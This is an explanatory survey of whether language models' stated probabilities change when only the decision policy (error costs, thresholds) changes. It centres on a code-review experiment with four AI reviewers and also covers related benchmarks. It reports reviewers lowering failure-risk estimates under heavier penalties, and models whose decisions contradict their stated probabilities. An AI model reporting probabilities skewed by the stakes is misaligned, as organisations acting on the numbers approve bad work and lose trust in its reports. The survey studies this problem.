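# Whether probabilities reported by language models change with the decision policy that uses them

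## What may change a probability and what should change only the decision

Organisations can ask a large language model how likely it is that a card payment is fraudulent, that a chatbot's reply is unsafe, that a patient will get worse or that a change to a program will break it. The number the model states, between 0 and 1, is its reported probability. A person or another piece of software then uses that number to choose an action, such as blocking the payment. The decision policy consists of everything that turns the number into an action, including the losses from each kind of error, the threshold, the limits on how many cases anyone can review, and the rule that picks the action. Standard decision theory treats what the user stands to lose as part of the policy, not the probability, so changing only the policy should leave the probability the same. Whether language models behave this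 way has to be tested.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which tests the question directly on models that review code, starts from a simple case. A reviewer estimates a 20% chance that a patch (a proposed change to a program) will fail. The organisation then decides that approving a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. It should now require a lower risk of failure before approving a patch. But the patch hasn't changed and the reviewer has learned nothing new about it, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

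### From a probability to an action

Write p for the probability that the patch fails, C_FA for the cost of a false acceptance (approving a patch that fails) and C_FR for the cost of a false rejection (turning away a patch that would have passed). Correct decisions cost nothing. Approving then has an expected loss of p × C_FA, and rejecting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is at least as cheap as approving when

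p × C_FA ≥ (1 − p) × C_FR,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the action with the lower expected penalty changes. With equal penalties, it is 1/(1 + 1), or .50. With a 10:1 penalty on false acceptance, it is 1/(10 + 1), or about .091.

The two policies lead to different decisions about the 20% patch, although the probability is 0.2 under both. If both errors count equally, approving has an expected loss of 0.2 and rejecting 0.8, so the organisation approves. Under the 10:1 policy, the expected loss from approving rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 while the loss from rejecting stays at 0.8, so the organisation rejects.

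*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows why a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In its example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. The bank can therefore refuse without pushing its estimate above 50%, as someone might be tempted to do if they thought fraud had to be more likely than not. For ordinary machine learning, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then working out the best decision explicitly from the estimated probabilities and the costs.

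Optimal decisions depend only on the relative size of the costs. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number doesn't change any optimal decision, so costs of $1,000 and $100 give the same threshold as costs of 10 and 1.

### What may move the number and what should not

Kudum and colleagues write the probability of failure as a function of the case, any outside evidence about it, and the failure rate that the reviewer assumes before looking. Adding the choice of event, which their formula takes as given, produces a list of things that may properly move a reported probability:

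- The definition of the event. "Fails the project's tests" and "contains a security flaw" are different events, and the same patch can have a 20% chance of one and a 3% chance of the other.
- The evidence. Suppose a second model checks the patch and raises a warning, and suppose this model is right about 80% of failing patches and 80% of passing ones. A warning is then four times as likely for a failing patch as for a passing one. The odds of failure go from 1:4 to 1:1, and the 20% becomes 50%.
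- The base rate, which is the share of cases in which the event occurs, before anyone examines the particular case. If the reviewer arrived at 20% by assuming that half of all patches fail, and in fact one in ten does, the starting odds drop from 1:1 to 1:9 and the 20% becomes about 2.7%.

The other list contains things that should leave the number alone:

- The error costs.
- The decision threshold, which follows from the costs.
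- Review capacity. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds has to choose ten patients, so the cutoff depends on who else came in that day. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, treat such quotas as a separate kind of decision problem, because giving one patient a bed takes it from another. A full ward is still no evidence about how ill the eleventh patient is.
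- The identity of the user, meaning whoever will read the number and act on it. The author of a patch is another matter: a record of careless work is evidence about the next patch.

Correcting for the base rate can legitimately reverse a decision. The corrected probability of 2.7% is below the 10:1 threshold of 9.1%, so the organisation should approve the patch. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction. It holds if the proportion of failing patches has changed but failing and passing patches each look as they did before. Medical models often need this correction. Developers deliberately train many medical scores on groups in which sick and healthy patients are more evenly balanced than in the clinics that will use them (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*).

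Some facts bear on both the probability and the decision. The size of a card payment affects how much the bank loses if it approves a fraud, and it may also help predict whether the payment is fraudulent. A fair test of a fraud model would therefore keep the payment the same and change only the stated cost of an error. The penalties for errors can also be evidence about the probability. An organisation might impose a 10:1 penalty because it has just had a run of bad patches, and a reader who guessed this would be right to raise their estimate of the base rate. Stating the base rate alongside the penalties removes most of the reason to guess.

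### Rubrics and decision policies

The word "policy" is ambiguous here because people use it for two different kinds of text. One kind is a rubric, which defines the event whose probability is being estimated. A company's content policy, for example, defines what counts as unsafe. It might forbid working instructions for a weapon but allow a history of the weapon's use. If the company widens its rubric to include any technical discussion of weapons, the probability that a borderline reply is unsafe should rise, because the definition of "unsafe" has changed. An unchanged probability would suggest that the model had not applied the new rubric.

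A decision policy applies after the event is defined. It might require the company's software to block any reply with at least a 30% chance of being unsafe, or count one missed unsafe reply as heavily as ten needless blocks. Neither instruction affects what the reply contains.

Real documents can mix definitions with decision rules. "When in doubt, treat the reply as unsafe" may well appear among the definitions in a rubric, but it is a decision threshold. If a model follows it by reporting 70% instead of 40%, and the software that receives the number also applies a low threshold, the company has counted its caution twice. An experimenter who changes the rubric and the costs together also cannot tell whether a shift in the probability was justified, because a change in definitions may affect it but a change in costs should not.

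### Stability and calibration

Kudum and colleagues call a reported probability policy-dependent if it changes when only the decision policy has changed. They distinguish this from ordinary miscalibration, and a model can have either fault without the other. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patches it gives a 20% chance of failing do fail.

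Suppose 100 patches are split into two groups of 50. In group A, 5 patches fail (10%), and in group B, 15 fail (30%). The table shows what four imaginary models might report.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | A 10%, B 30% under both policies | A 20%, B 60% under both policies |
| Policy-dependent | A 20%, B 20% under equal costs; A 10%, B 30% under 10:1 | A 20%, B 60% under equal costs; A 5%, B 15% under 10:1 |

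A model's probabilities can change with the policy and still be calibrated under each one, because calibration is a property of groups of cases. Under equal costs, this model gives every patch the overall failure rate of 20%, and 20 of the 100 patches fail. In their clinical paper, Flores and colleagues mention a similar case in weather forecasting, the "climatological" forecast, which gives the same figure every day and is perfectly calibrated but no help in making decisions. Under the 10:1 policy, the same model separates the groups correctly, so it is calibrated there as well. Checking calibration under each policy separately would therefore not reveal that the probability for every patch had changed.

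Miscalibration alone is fairly easy to handle. An analyst can compare the stable model's reports with outcomes once and find that it doubles every risk. Halving each report then corrects the error for any set of costs, at least until the model or the mix of cases changes. Doubling the threshold from .091 to .182 instead would lead to the same decisions.

No single correction works for the model that doubles risks under equal costs and halves them under the 10:1 policy. A report of 20% from this model means a true risk of 10% if the prompt contained equal costs, and 40% if it contained the 10:1 penalty. If the organisation moves to a 3:1 penalty, it will have no correction until it has collected outcomes under the new policy. Until the errors are corrected, they cost money. Under the 10:1 policy, the model reports a 5% risk for group A, which is below the threshold, so the organisation approves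 all 50 patches. Five fail at a cost of 10 each, for a total of 50, whereas rejecting the whole group would have cost 45.

Kudum and colleagues point out that software teams can run into this problem in their ordinary work. They may store a score for later use, recalibrate it, compare it between versions of a model, or pass it to colleagues whose decisions have different consequences. These uses all assume that 20% means the same thing wherever it came from.

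### The Brier score

The accuracy of a set of probabilities needs a measure of its own. A common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores .25. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are twice the modern ones for events of this kind.)

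Brier was worried about outside pressure on the forecaster, though the pressure he had in mind came from grading. Forecasters could "hedge", stating whatever would earn a good mark instead of what they expected. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and the squared difference has the property he needed. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but states r. The expected score is

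q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The forecaster's report does not affect q(1 − q). The remaining term is smallest, at zero, when r equals q, so an honest report has the best expected score.

The score depends on more than calibration. On the 100 patches above, reporting 10% for group A and 30% for group B scores .150. Reporting 20% for every patch is just as well calibrated but scores worse, at .160, because it gives both groups the same probability. The model that doubles every risk scores .200.

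In the *Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues set out the known result that the Brier score is proportional to the loss from acting on the reported probabilities at the threshold the costs imply, averaged over all possible cost ratios with equal weight. This makes the score a reasonable measure for a probability that many people with different costs will share, but less suitable for a single user with known costs. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the average includes cost ratios no clinician would find plausible, and Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a chosen range. A good Brier score is also no evidence that the probabilities are stable across policies. The calibrated but policy-dependent model in the table scores .160 under one policy and .150 under the other, and neither score would raise concern.

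### Rudner and Jeffrey on values and probabilities

In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether an expert can report a probability and leave the value judgments to someone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep values out of their work because it includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, a phrase that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

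Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if acceptance depends on the consequences of error, a scientist cannot accept a hypothesis on everybody's behalf, because the consequences differ between users. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child may need more confidence in that hypothesis than a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. Holding both to the stricter standard would be wrong for the veterinarian. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them a single probability and let each decide according to what is at stake. An organisation follows the same division of labour when it asks a model for a risk estimate and then weighs the consequences of error itself.

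Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p already means accepting another hypothesis, about that probability, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still considered this one of the most serious objections to his own view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it, though he thought they could not save Rudner's view.

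The objection has some force for language models too. The stakes can reasonably influence how much of the code the reviewer reads, which past cases supply the base rate, and whether to report 20% or a range from 10% to 30%. If a heavy penalty leads a team to run more tests, the results may well change the probability, because they are new evidence. But it is hard to argue from this that the probability should change while the event, the evidence and the base rate stay fixed. In Rudner's own example, the stakes set the threshold that the probability has to reach, which makes sense only if the threshold and the probability are separate. According to a distinction that Elliott (2011) describes and many later writers have relied on, values may influence how much evidence a claim needs but are not themselves reasons to accept it. If a 10:1 penalty lowered the reviewer's probability from 20% to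 12%, the penalty would wrongly serve as a reason to think the patch is safer.

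## The code-review experiment: same patch, different error costs

Kudum and colleagues gave four AI code reviewers the same patches under two decision policies, one with equal penalties for both errors and one with a 10:1 penalty for approving a bad patch. The reported probability of failure changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Part of that change is ordinary variation, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, but for three of the four reviewers the change was clearly larger than this variation. The probabilities from all four led to worse decisions when they came from the 10:1 prompt. The work is a preprint, and Kudum and colleagues say their data do not establish how models behave outside code review.

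Companies do change their decision policies while still using the same risk score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves some changes to Meta's software without a human reviewer. One of its checks is a machine-learned score of the risk that a change will cause trouble in production, and about 20 features across the company use that score. Organisations within the company can set their own thresholds. By default, a change written by a person has to be among the safest 5%, while changes from some AI tools with a good record only need to be among the safest 50%. Meta also relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. At Meta, a dedicated model produces the score and the software then compares it with the threshold. Kudum and colleagues studied a riskier arrangement, in which a language model reads the threshold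 and produces the score in the same response.

### The patches and the reviewers

The experiment uses 360 issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) from 201 open-source Python projects. They come from *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a collection assembled automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each issue comes with the fix the project adopted and the tests that accompanied it. An issue qualifies only if at least one of those tests fails on the old code, every failing test passes after the fix, and the fix breaks none of the tests that passed before.

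Kudum and colleagues took their patches from a public set of attempts by another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to resolve these issues. For each issue they kept one patch that had passed the tests and one that had failed, for a total of 720 patches, half of them bad. They relied on the stored test results and did not rerun the full tests on every patch.

"Failure" therefore means failing a particular set of tests, and some of the tests are faulty. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that a test may reject a correct solution, and the model they trained to spot such tests was right only 67% of the time. In their own checks, Kudum and colleagues found an issue whose wording allowed a solution that the tests rejected. They also found two patches that made identical changes to the program itself, although one had passed and the other had failed.

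Many projects also require more of a patch than passing the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed similar tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. Even after adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the patch did not fix the problem.

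Faulty tests make the reviewers look more or less accurate than they are. But faulty tests can't explain why a reviewer would give two different probabilities for the same patch, since the reviewer is predicting the same test result under both prompts.

The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran inside OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Each saw the issue, the whole patch and the code within 40 lines of every change. They could not run the program or see the tests, and they had no memory of earlier calls. Kudum and colleagues did not control settings such as randomness across the four companies' services, so the results describe the systems as deployed, not the underlying models.

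In many of the prompts, the reviewer also saw a card that read either WARNING or CLEAR. For the main results, the card came from a monitor, a separate model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) that had already scored the patch. The card was a weak guide, since it read WARNING for 54.5% of the failing patches used for those results and 35% of the passing ones.

Each reviewer answered 3,948 prompts, for 15,792 responses in all. The risk-only prompts ask how likely the patch is to fail, without mentioning costs, a threshold or a choice of action. The main comparison uses joint prompts, which show the decision policy and ask for both a probability and an action.

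### What changed in the prompt

The joint prompts came in four versions:

| Version | Stated failure rate | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Printed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | .50 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| Low base rate | .10 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| 10:1 | .50 | 10 | 1 | .091 |
| 20:1 | .50 | 20 | 1 | .048 |

The equal-cost and 10:1 prompts differ only in the two lines that give the costs and the threshold. Kudum and colleagues checked 640 matched pairs (two calls on the same patch with the same card) and found the rest of the text identical byte for byte. They also balanced the order in which each reviewer received the versions.

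Both prompts give the failure rate as .50, which is the actual rate in the sample, so a reviewer has little reason to treat the heavier penalty as evidence of how many patches fail.

However, the costs and the threshold always change together, so the experiment can't show which of them affects the reported probability. A reviewer may be reacting to the high cost of bad approvals or to an unusual number in the prompt, since the threshold is written to twelve decimal places, as 0.090909090909. Kudum and colleagues propose a further experiment that would vary the cost text, the threshold text and some irrelevant numbers separately.

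### The base-rate control

Kudum and colleagues also lowered the stated failure rate from .50 to .10, keeping the costs and threshold fixed, to check whether the reviewers responded to a number that should affect their probabilities. This check was needed because a reviewer that ignored every number in the prompt would give stable probabilities but be useless.

They ran this check on a controlled panel of 160 patch-card combinations per reviewer, with prompts that described the card as 80% reliable. They used the same panel to estimate the average effect of the 10:1 policy. A minus sign means the reported risk of failure went down, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

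| Reviewer | Base rate lowered from .50 to .10 | Costs changed from 1:1 to 10:1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −.204 (−.237 to −.168) | −.068 (−.111 to −.024) |
| Grok | −.239 (−.279 to −.195) | +.001 (−.028 to +.028) |
| Mistral | −.094 (−.112 to −.076) | −.079 (−.102 to −.057) |
| GPT/Codex | −.179 (−.207 to −.149) | −.096 (−.125 to −.069) |

All four reviewers lowered their estimates when the stated base rate fell, as they should have, but probably not by enough. Going from a base rate of .50 to .10 divides the odds of failure by nine, so an estimate of 50% should fall to 10%, and an estimate of 80% to about 31%. Smaller drops are correct only for patches that already looked very safe or almost certain to fail. But half the patches in the panel failed regardless of the base rate stated in the prompt, so the check can show only that the estimates moved in the right direction, not that the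 new ones were accurate.

The right-hand column should contain only zeros, apart from noise. But Mistral's estimates fell almost as much when the costs changed as when the failure rate dropped fivefold. GPT/Codex's estimates changed about half as much with the costs as with the failure rate.

DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT/Codex reported a lower risk when bad approvals were penalised more heavily, although one might expect careful reviewers to report a higher one. An organisation that adopts the 10:1 policy lowers its risk threshold to make approval harder, but lower risk estimates counteract this by making approval easier.

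Some of Grok's estimates went up and others went down, so its average hardly moved. Raising the penalty further, to 20:1, produced no consistent pattern across the reviewers, although Mistral often gave the printed threshold as its probability.

### How far individual estimates moved

Rises and falls can cancel out in an average, so Kudum and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A rise of ten points and a fall of ten points both count as ten. Across 400 patches from 200 issues, with the monitor's actual card in the prompt, the average change was .148 for DeepSeek, .136 for Grok, .169 for Mistral and .153 for GPT/Codex.

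Few estimates stayed exactly the same. GPT/Codex gave the same probability under both policies for 8.5% of the patches, Mistral for 11% and Grok for 11.5%. DeepSeek did so for 31%, but its other estimates changed by about 21 points on average.

Some of this would have happened without any change of policy. To find out how much, the researchers repeated calls with an unchanged prompt for 40 combinations of patch and card per reviewer. The movement between those repeated calls is the noise floor. They subtracted it from the movement between the two policies on the same 40 combinations:

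| Reviewer | Equal costs to 10:1 | Same prompt repeated | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .174 | .154 | .020 (−.027 to .066) |
| Grok | .090 | .052 | .038 (.013 to .066) |
| Mistral | .114 | .046 | .068 (.047 to .095) |
| GPT/Codex | .154 | .105 | .049 (.029 to .069) |

The excess is a fairer measure of the policy's effect than the headline figure of 14 to 17 points, and it is much smaller. It is between 4 and 7 points for Grok, Mistral and GPT/Codex, and all three intervals exclude zero. For GPT/Codex, about two-thirds of the movement also appears when the prompt is unchanged. Subtracting one average movement from another is only one way to remove the noise, and it tends to understate a small, steady shift, so these estimates may be somewhat low.

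DeepSeek's answers vary so much from call to call that 40 pairs are too few to distinguish an excess of zero from one of six points. The controlled panel gives better evidence that the policy affected it. Random variation should largely cancel out over 160 pairs, but DeepSeek's average fell by .068 and the interval excludes zero. Grok's average didn't shift, but its answers moved more than the noise explains. The evidence that the policy matters is strongest for Mistral and GPT/Codex, which show both an average shift and movement beyond the noise.

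### One rule for both sets of numbers

A change in a reported probability causes no loss unless it changes a decision. Suppose a patch has a 15% chance of failing, and the reviewer correctly reports .15 under equal error costs. An organisation that applies the 10:1 rule to this number rejects the patch, because .15 is above the threshold of .091. The expected loss is .85, the probability that the patch is good.

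Suppose that the reviewer reads the 10:1 policy first and reports .08 for the same patch. The number is below .091, so the organisation approves the patch. Its expected loss is .15 × 10 = 1.5, which is .65 more than if it had rejected the patch. A seven-point drop from .60 to .53 would not have changed the expected loss, because the organisation would have rejected the patch either way.

Kudum and colleagues measured the effect of such slips on losses for the same 400 patches. They took two probabilities for each patch, one from the equal-cost prompt and one from the 10:1 prompt. They then applied the 10:1 rule to both, rejecting a patch if its probability was at or above the printed threshold and approving it otherwise. Approving a patch that failed added 10 to the loss, and rejecting one that passed added 1. They added up the losses for the two patches in each issue and averaged over the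 200 issues. Since the patches, the rule and the costs are the same in both calculations, any difference in the loss comes from the probabilities.

They also calculated the loss from the actions that the reviewers themselves chose in the 10:1 prompt. Lower is better in this table:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own action in the 10:1 prompt | Rule applied to the 10:1 probability | Rule applied to the equal-cost probability |
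|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT/Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |
| Reject every patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Rejecting every patch loses exactly 1 per issue, because it turns away one good patch and accepts no bad ones. All four reviewers lost more than this when they chose the action under the 10:1 policy, although they had lost less under equal costs, between .705 and .965.

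For every reviewer, the equal-cost probabilities led to a smaller loss than the 10:1 probabilities. The difference was 2.450 for GPT/Codex, 1.430 for Mistral, 1.270 for DeepSeek and 0.235 for Grok, and all four intervals exclude zero. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that the change in the probabilities does harm, and it includes DeepSeek, whose result was unclear in the comparison with repeated calls.

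The losses also indicate roughly how many failing patches the rule approved. With GPT/Codex's 10:1 probabilities, the rule must have approved at least 51 of the 200 failing patches, since fewer could not produce a loss of 3.530. With its equal-cost probabilities, the same rule approved six patches, two of which failed. For DeepSeek, the number of failing patches approved fell from at least 28 to three, and for Mistral from at least 29 to one.

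Reviewers' failures to follow the rule added little to their losses. GPT/Codex chose the action the rule prescribed for its stated probability 96.8% of the time, and Grok did so 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek did so 73.8% of the time, but following the rule exactly would have reduced its loss by .150, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An organisation that checked only whether each action matched the stated probability would therefore have found little wrong with GPT/Codex, the reviewer with the largest loss.

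The equal-cost probabilities did not lead to good decisions either. None of them did better than rejecting every patch, and they came close only because the rule approved almost nothing, from 0% of patches for Grok to 2.25% for Mistral. Even when Kudum and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt and combined the reviewer's score with the monitor's, the resulting system approved no patches at 10:1.

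Under a 10:1 rule, underestimates add far more to the loss than overestimates do, so higher numbers could have reduced a reviewer's loss in this setting whether or not they were accurate. The probabilities also became less accurate under the 10:1 policy. The Brier score, which doesn't depend on the 10:1 costs, got worse for all four reviewers, by .032 on average. Scores ranged from .232 to .262 under equal costs and from .268 to .308 under the 10:1 policy, where all four reviewers did worse than the .25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

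Rejecting everything is also an unusually strong baseline here because half of the patches fail. If only 5% failed, approving every patch would cost .50 per patch under the 10:1 policy, and rejecting every patch would cost .95. Under that policy, rejecting everything costs less than approving everything only when more than 9.1% of patches fail.

A failure rate of one half is plausible for this AI programmer. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, which describes the pool from which the patches came, reports that 32,161 of 67,074 attempts succeeded, so about 52% failed. But Kudum and colleagues kept only issues with at least one success and one failure, which excludes issues the model always or never solved. The review queue that Adams and colleagues describe at Meta also includes changes written by people and routine clean-ups by conventional software. The losses in the table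 therefore can't be used to estimate what a company would lose. The failure rate matters less for the changes in the estimates, which compare each patch with itself.

The reviewers were not very good at the task. Kudum and colleagues scored the probabilities from the risk-only prompts after correcting them with a separate set of patches. The Brier scores were .250 for DeepSeek, .249 for Mistral, .242 for Grok and .222 for GPT/Codex, compared with .25 for a constant guess of 50%. Of the two patches for each issue, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the failing one the higher risk only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, while GPT/Codex did so 73.5% of the time.

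GPT/Codex was the best of the four reviewers at telling good patches from bad ones, but its average estimate fell the most under the 10:1 policy and its decisions had the highest error costs. Although four reviewers is a small sample, these results don't support the idea that the effect might be smaller in tasks where models have better evidence. The reasoning behind that idea is that a reviewer that can barely tell the patches apart has little evidence to anchor its estimate.

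## Other experiments that change the stakes and watch the stated belief

Experiments outside code review have given mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong exam answer to as much as 100 points, and the models' average confidence hardly changed. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) added payoffs to questions about borrowers, patients and machines, and six small models changed their estimates by much more than random variation explains. Part of this disagreement arises because the two experiments made different comparisons.

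### Confidence in exam answers as the penalty rises

Wang and colleagues call their test RiskEval. A model receives an exam question and a scoring rule. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and abstaining scores zero. The model decides whether to answer and states its confidence c, the probability that its answer is correct. Answering has an expected score of

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ,

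which is at least as good as abstaining when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of .50, a penalty of 10 gives about .909, and a penalty of 100 gives about .990. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 1, for an expected score of .6. It should abstain when the penalty is 10, because answering would lose 1.2 points on average. (This threshold applies to the probability of being right. With a penalty of 10, the model should tolerate at most a 9.1% chance of being wrong, the same figure as under the 10:1 policy in code review.)

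The prompt states the scoring rule but not the threshold, and only the size of the penalty changes between versions. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the hardest of the three. The table gives the average stated confidence for five of the models.

| Model | HLE, all penalties | HLE, penalties of 10 or more | GPQA, all penalties | GPQA, penalties of 10 or more |
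|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | .886 | .888 | .942 | .945 |
| GPT-5-mini | .687 | .670 | .857 | .859 |
| GPT-5-nano | .512 | .506 | .679 | .675 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | .880 | .875 | .803 | .800 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | .934 | .935 | .941 | .916 |

Across all ten models and three question sets, the largest difference of this kind is .025, for Qwen on GPQA. The averages over all penalties include the high penalties, so the true difference between low and high penalties is somewhat larger, but still only a few points.

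The models' decisions hardly changed either. They kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty made abstaining a much better choice. On HLE, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged about 51% under penalties that justified answering only at a confidence of at least 91%, and it made the choice its confidence implied on only 19% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, it made almost no difference.

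In their abstract, Wang and colleagues list the models' failure to adjust their confidence as a shortcoming, but in an appendix they rightly call the same stability desirable.

However, flat confidence is only weak evidence that the models keep probabilities and penalties separate. A model that ignored the penalty would also report the same confidence every time and keep answering every question, and RiskEval has no equivalent of the base-rate check in the code-review experiment. The GSM8K results add little, since most models were about 98% to 100% confident on those problems and nearly always right. On HLE, the stable confidence levels were inaccurate. The models' Brier scores ranged from .327 to .791, so all ten would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

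Other models have responded to penalties at least a little. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, reports refusals on GPQA for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One model refused 2% of the questions with no penalty for wrong answers and 22% when the penalty was eight times the reward for a correct one. When correct answers earned nothing and wrong ones still lost a point, it refused 42%, although it should have refused them all. The other two never refused more than 7%. The prompt may have encouraged refusals, because it included an instruction to score as high as possible and a letter for refusing, whereas RiskEval's basic prompt had an instruction to give the "best answer".

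The researchers read 100 of the responses and found that only 4 weighed the payoffs by their probabilities. When the same payoffs applied to a guessing game with four boxes and one prize, 95 out of 100 responses weighed them this way. The models could do the calculation but rarely did it while working on a science question. In one response, a model put its confidence at 95% and then reasoned that a penalty of 8 outweighed a reward of 1, although answering was worth .95 − .40 = .55 points on average. The penalty led the model to make the wrong decision, but the model did not lower its probability to justify that decision.

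### Estimates before and after payoffs appear

Yamin and colleagues built their benchmark from 20 public datasets on topics such as credit-card defaults, hospital readmissions, phishing websites and machine failures. They rewrote ten records from each dataset as short descriptions, for a total of 200 cases. For each case, they first asked the model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning actions or payoffs, and used the average as the model's reference belief. In a fresh conversation, they then gave the model the same description and a decision problem, and asked for both a probability and an action.

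One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model must estimate the chance that the student drops out and decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out, so support is worth offering if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The prompt does not include this threshold.

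The benchmark uses five pairs of costs. At one end, acting needlessly is ten times as costly as failing to act, and at the other the ratio is reversed. The resulting thresholds are .909, .833, .500, .167 and .091. Each decision also appears in eight framings. With a threshold of .091, for example, the model may have to decide whether to:

- buy insurance against a loss of 1,100 for a premium of 100
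- stake 100 on a bet that would win 1,000
- take a flat fee of 100 or a payment of 1,100 that depends on the event.

Two of the eight framings give only the relative size of the costs or rewards. Each model answered 16,000 decision prompts in each prompting style, covering 200 cases, five cost pairs and eight framings, with two repetitions of each combination.

The main measure is the size of the change from the reference belief, whatever its direction, after removing an estimate of the random variation between calls. The models were three sizes of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Before any special training, they produced these results:

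| Prompting style | Movement beyond noise, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Probability and action only | .16 to .24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with or without a worked example | .10 to .27 |

These shifts are large compared with those in the code-review figures, where removing the noise in the same way gives only about .07 to .11 for the four reviewers. Asking for reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts, although the largest Gemma and the largest Qwen kept their beliefs fairly stable when they reasoned step by step. Yamin and colleagues pool the untrained models' results over all domains and cost pairs, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether, say, medical estimates moved more than financial ones.

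The models also often failed to act on the probabilities they stated. When they gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability. With step-by-step reasoning, the error rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the three most consistent models, but was still 15% to 50% for the smaller ones.

The benchmark compares estimates made without payoffs to estimates made with them, so it does not quite show that the models' probabilities depend on the policy. A model might put the student's risk at 30% when it is given only the record and at 50% when it is given a decision problem with any of the five cost pairs. The benchmark would count this as a shift of 20 points, even though changing the costs did not change the probability. The cause might then be the longer prompt, or having to give two answers instead of one.

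Some of the movement in the estimates could be reasonable. A bookmaker who pays 1,000 on a stake of 100 presumably thinks the event has less than about a 9% chance, and an insurer who charges 100 to cover a loss of 1,100 presumably thinks something similar. A model that lowered its estimate after seeing these prices would be treating them as evidence from someone who may know more. This objection applies less to the support decision and the two framings with relative costs. Separate results for each framing and cost pair would show how much the prices matter.

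### Whether actions reveal more than the stated probability

A stable probability is of limited use if the model's decisions don't follow it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's stated probabilities and its decisions could both come from one roughly rational agent. Their four diagnostic tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever, and colic in crying infants. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it decided whether to diagnose the same patient with the condition, rule it out, or defer.

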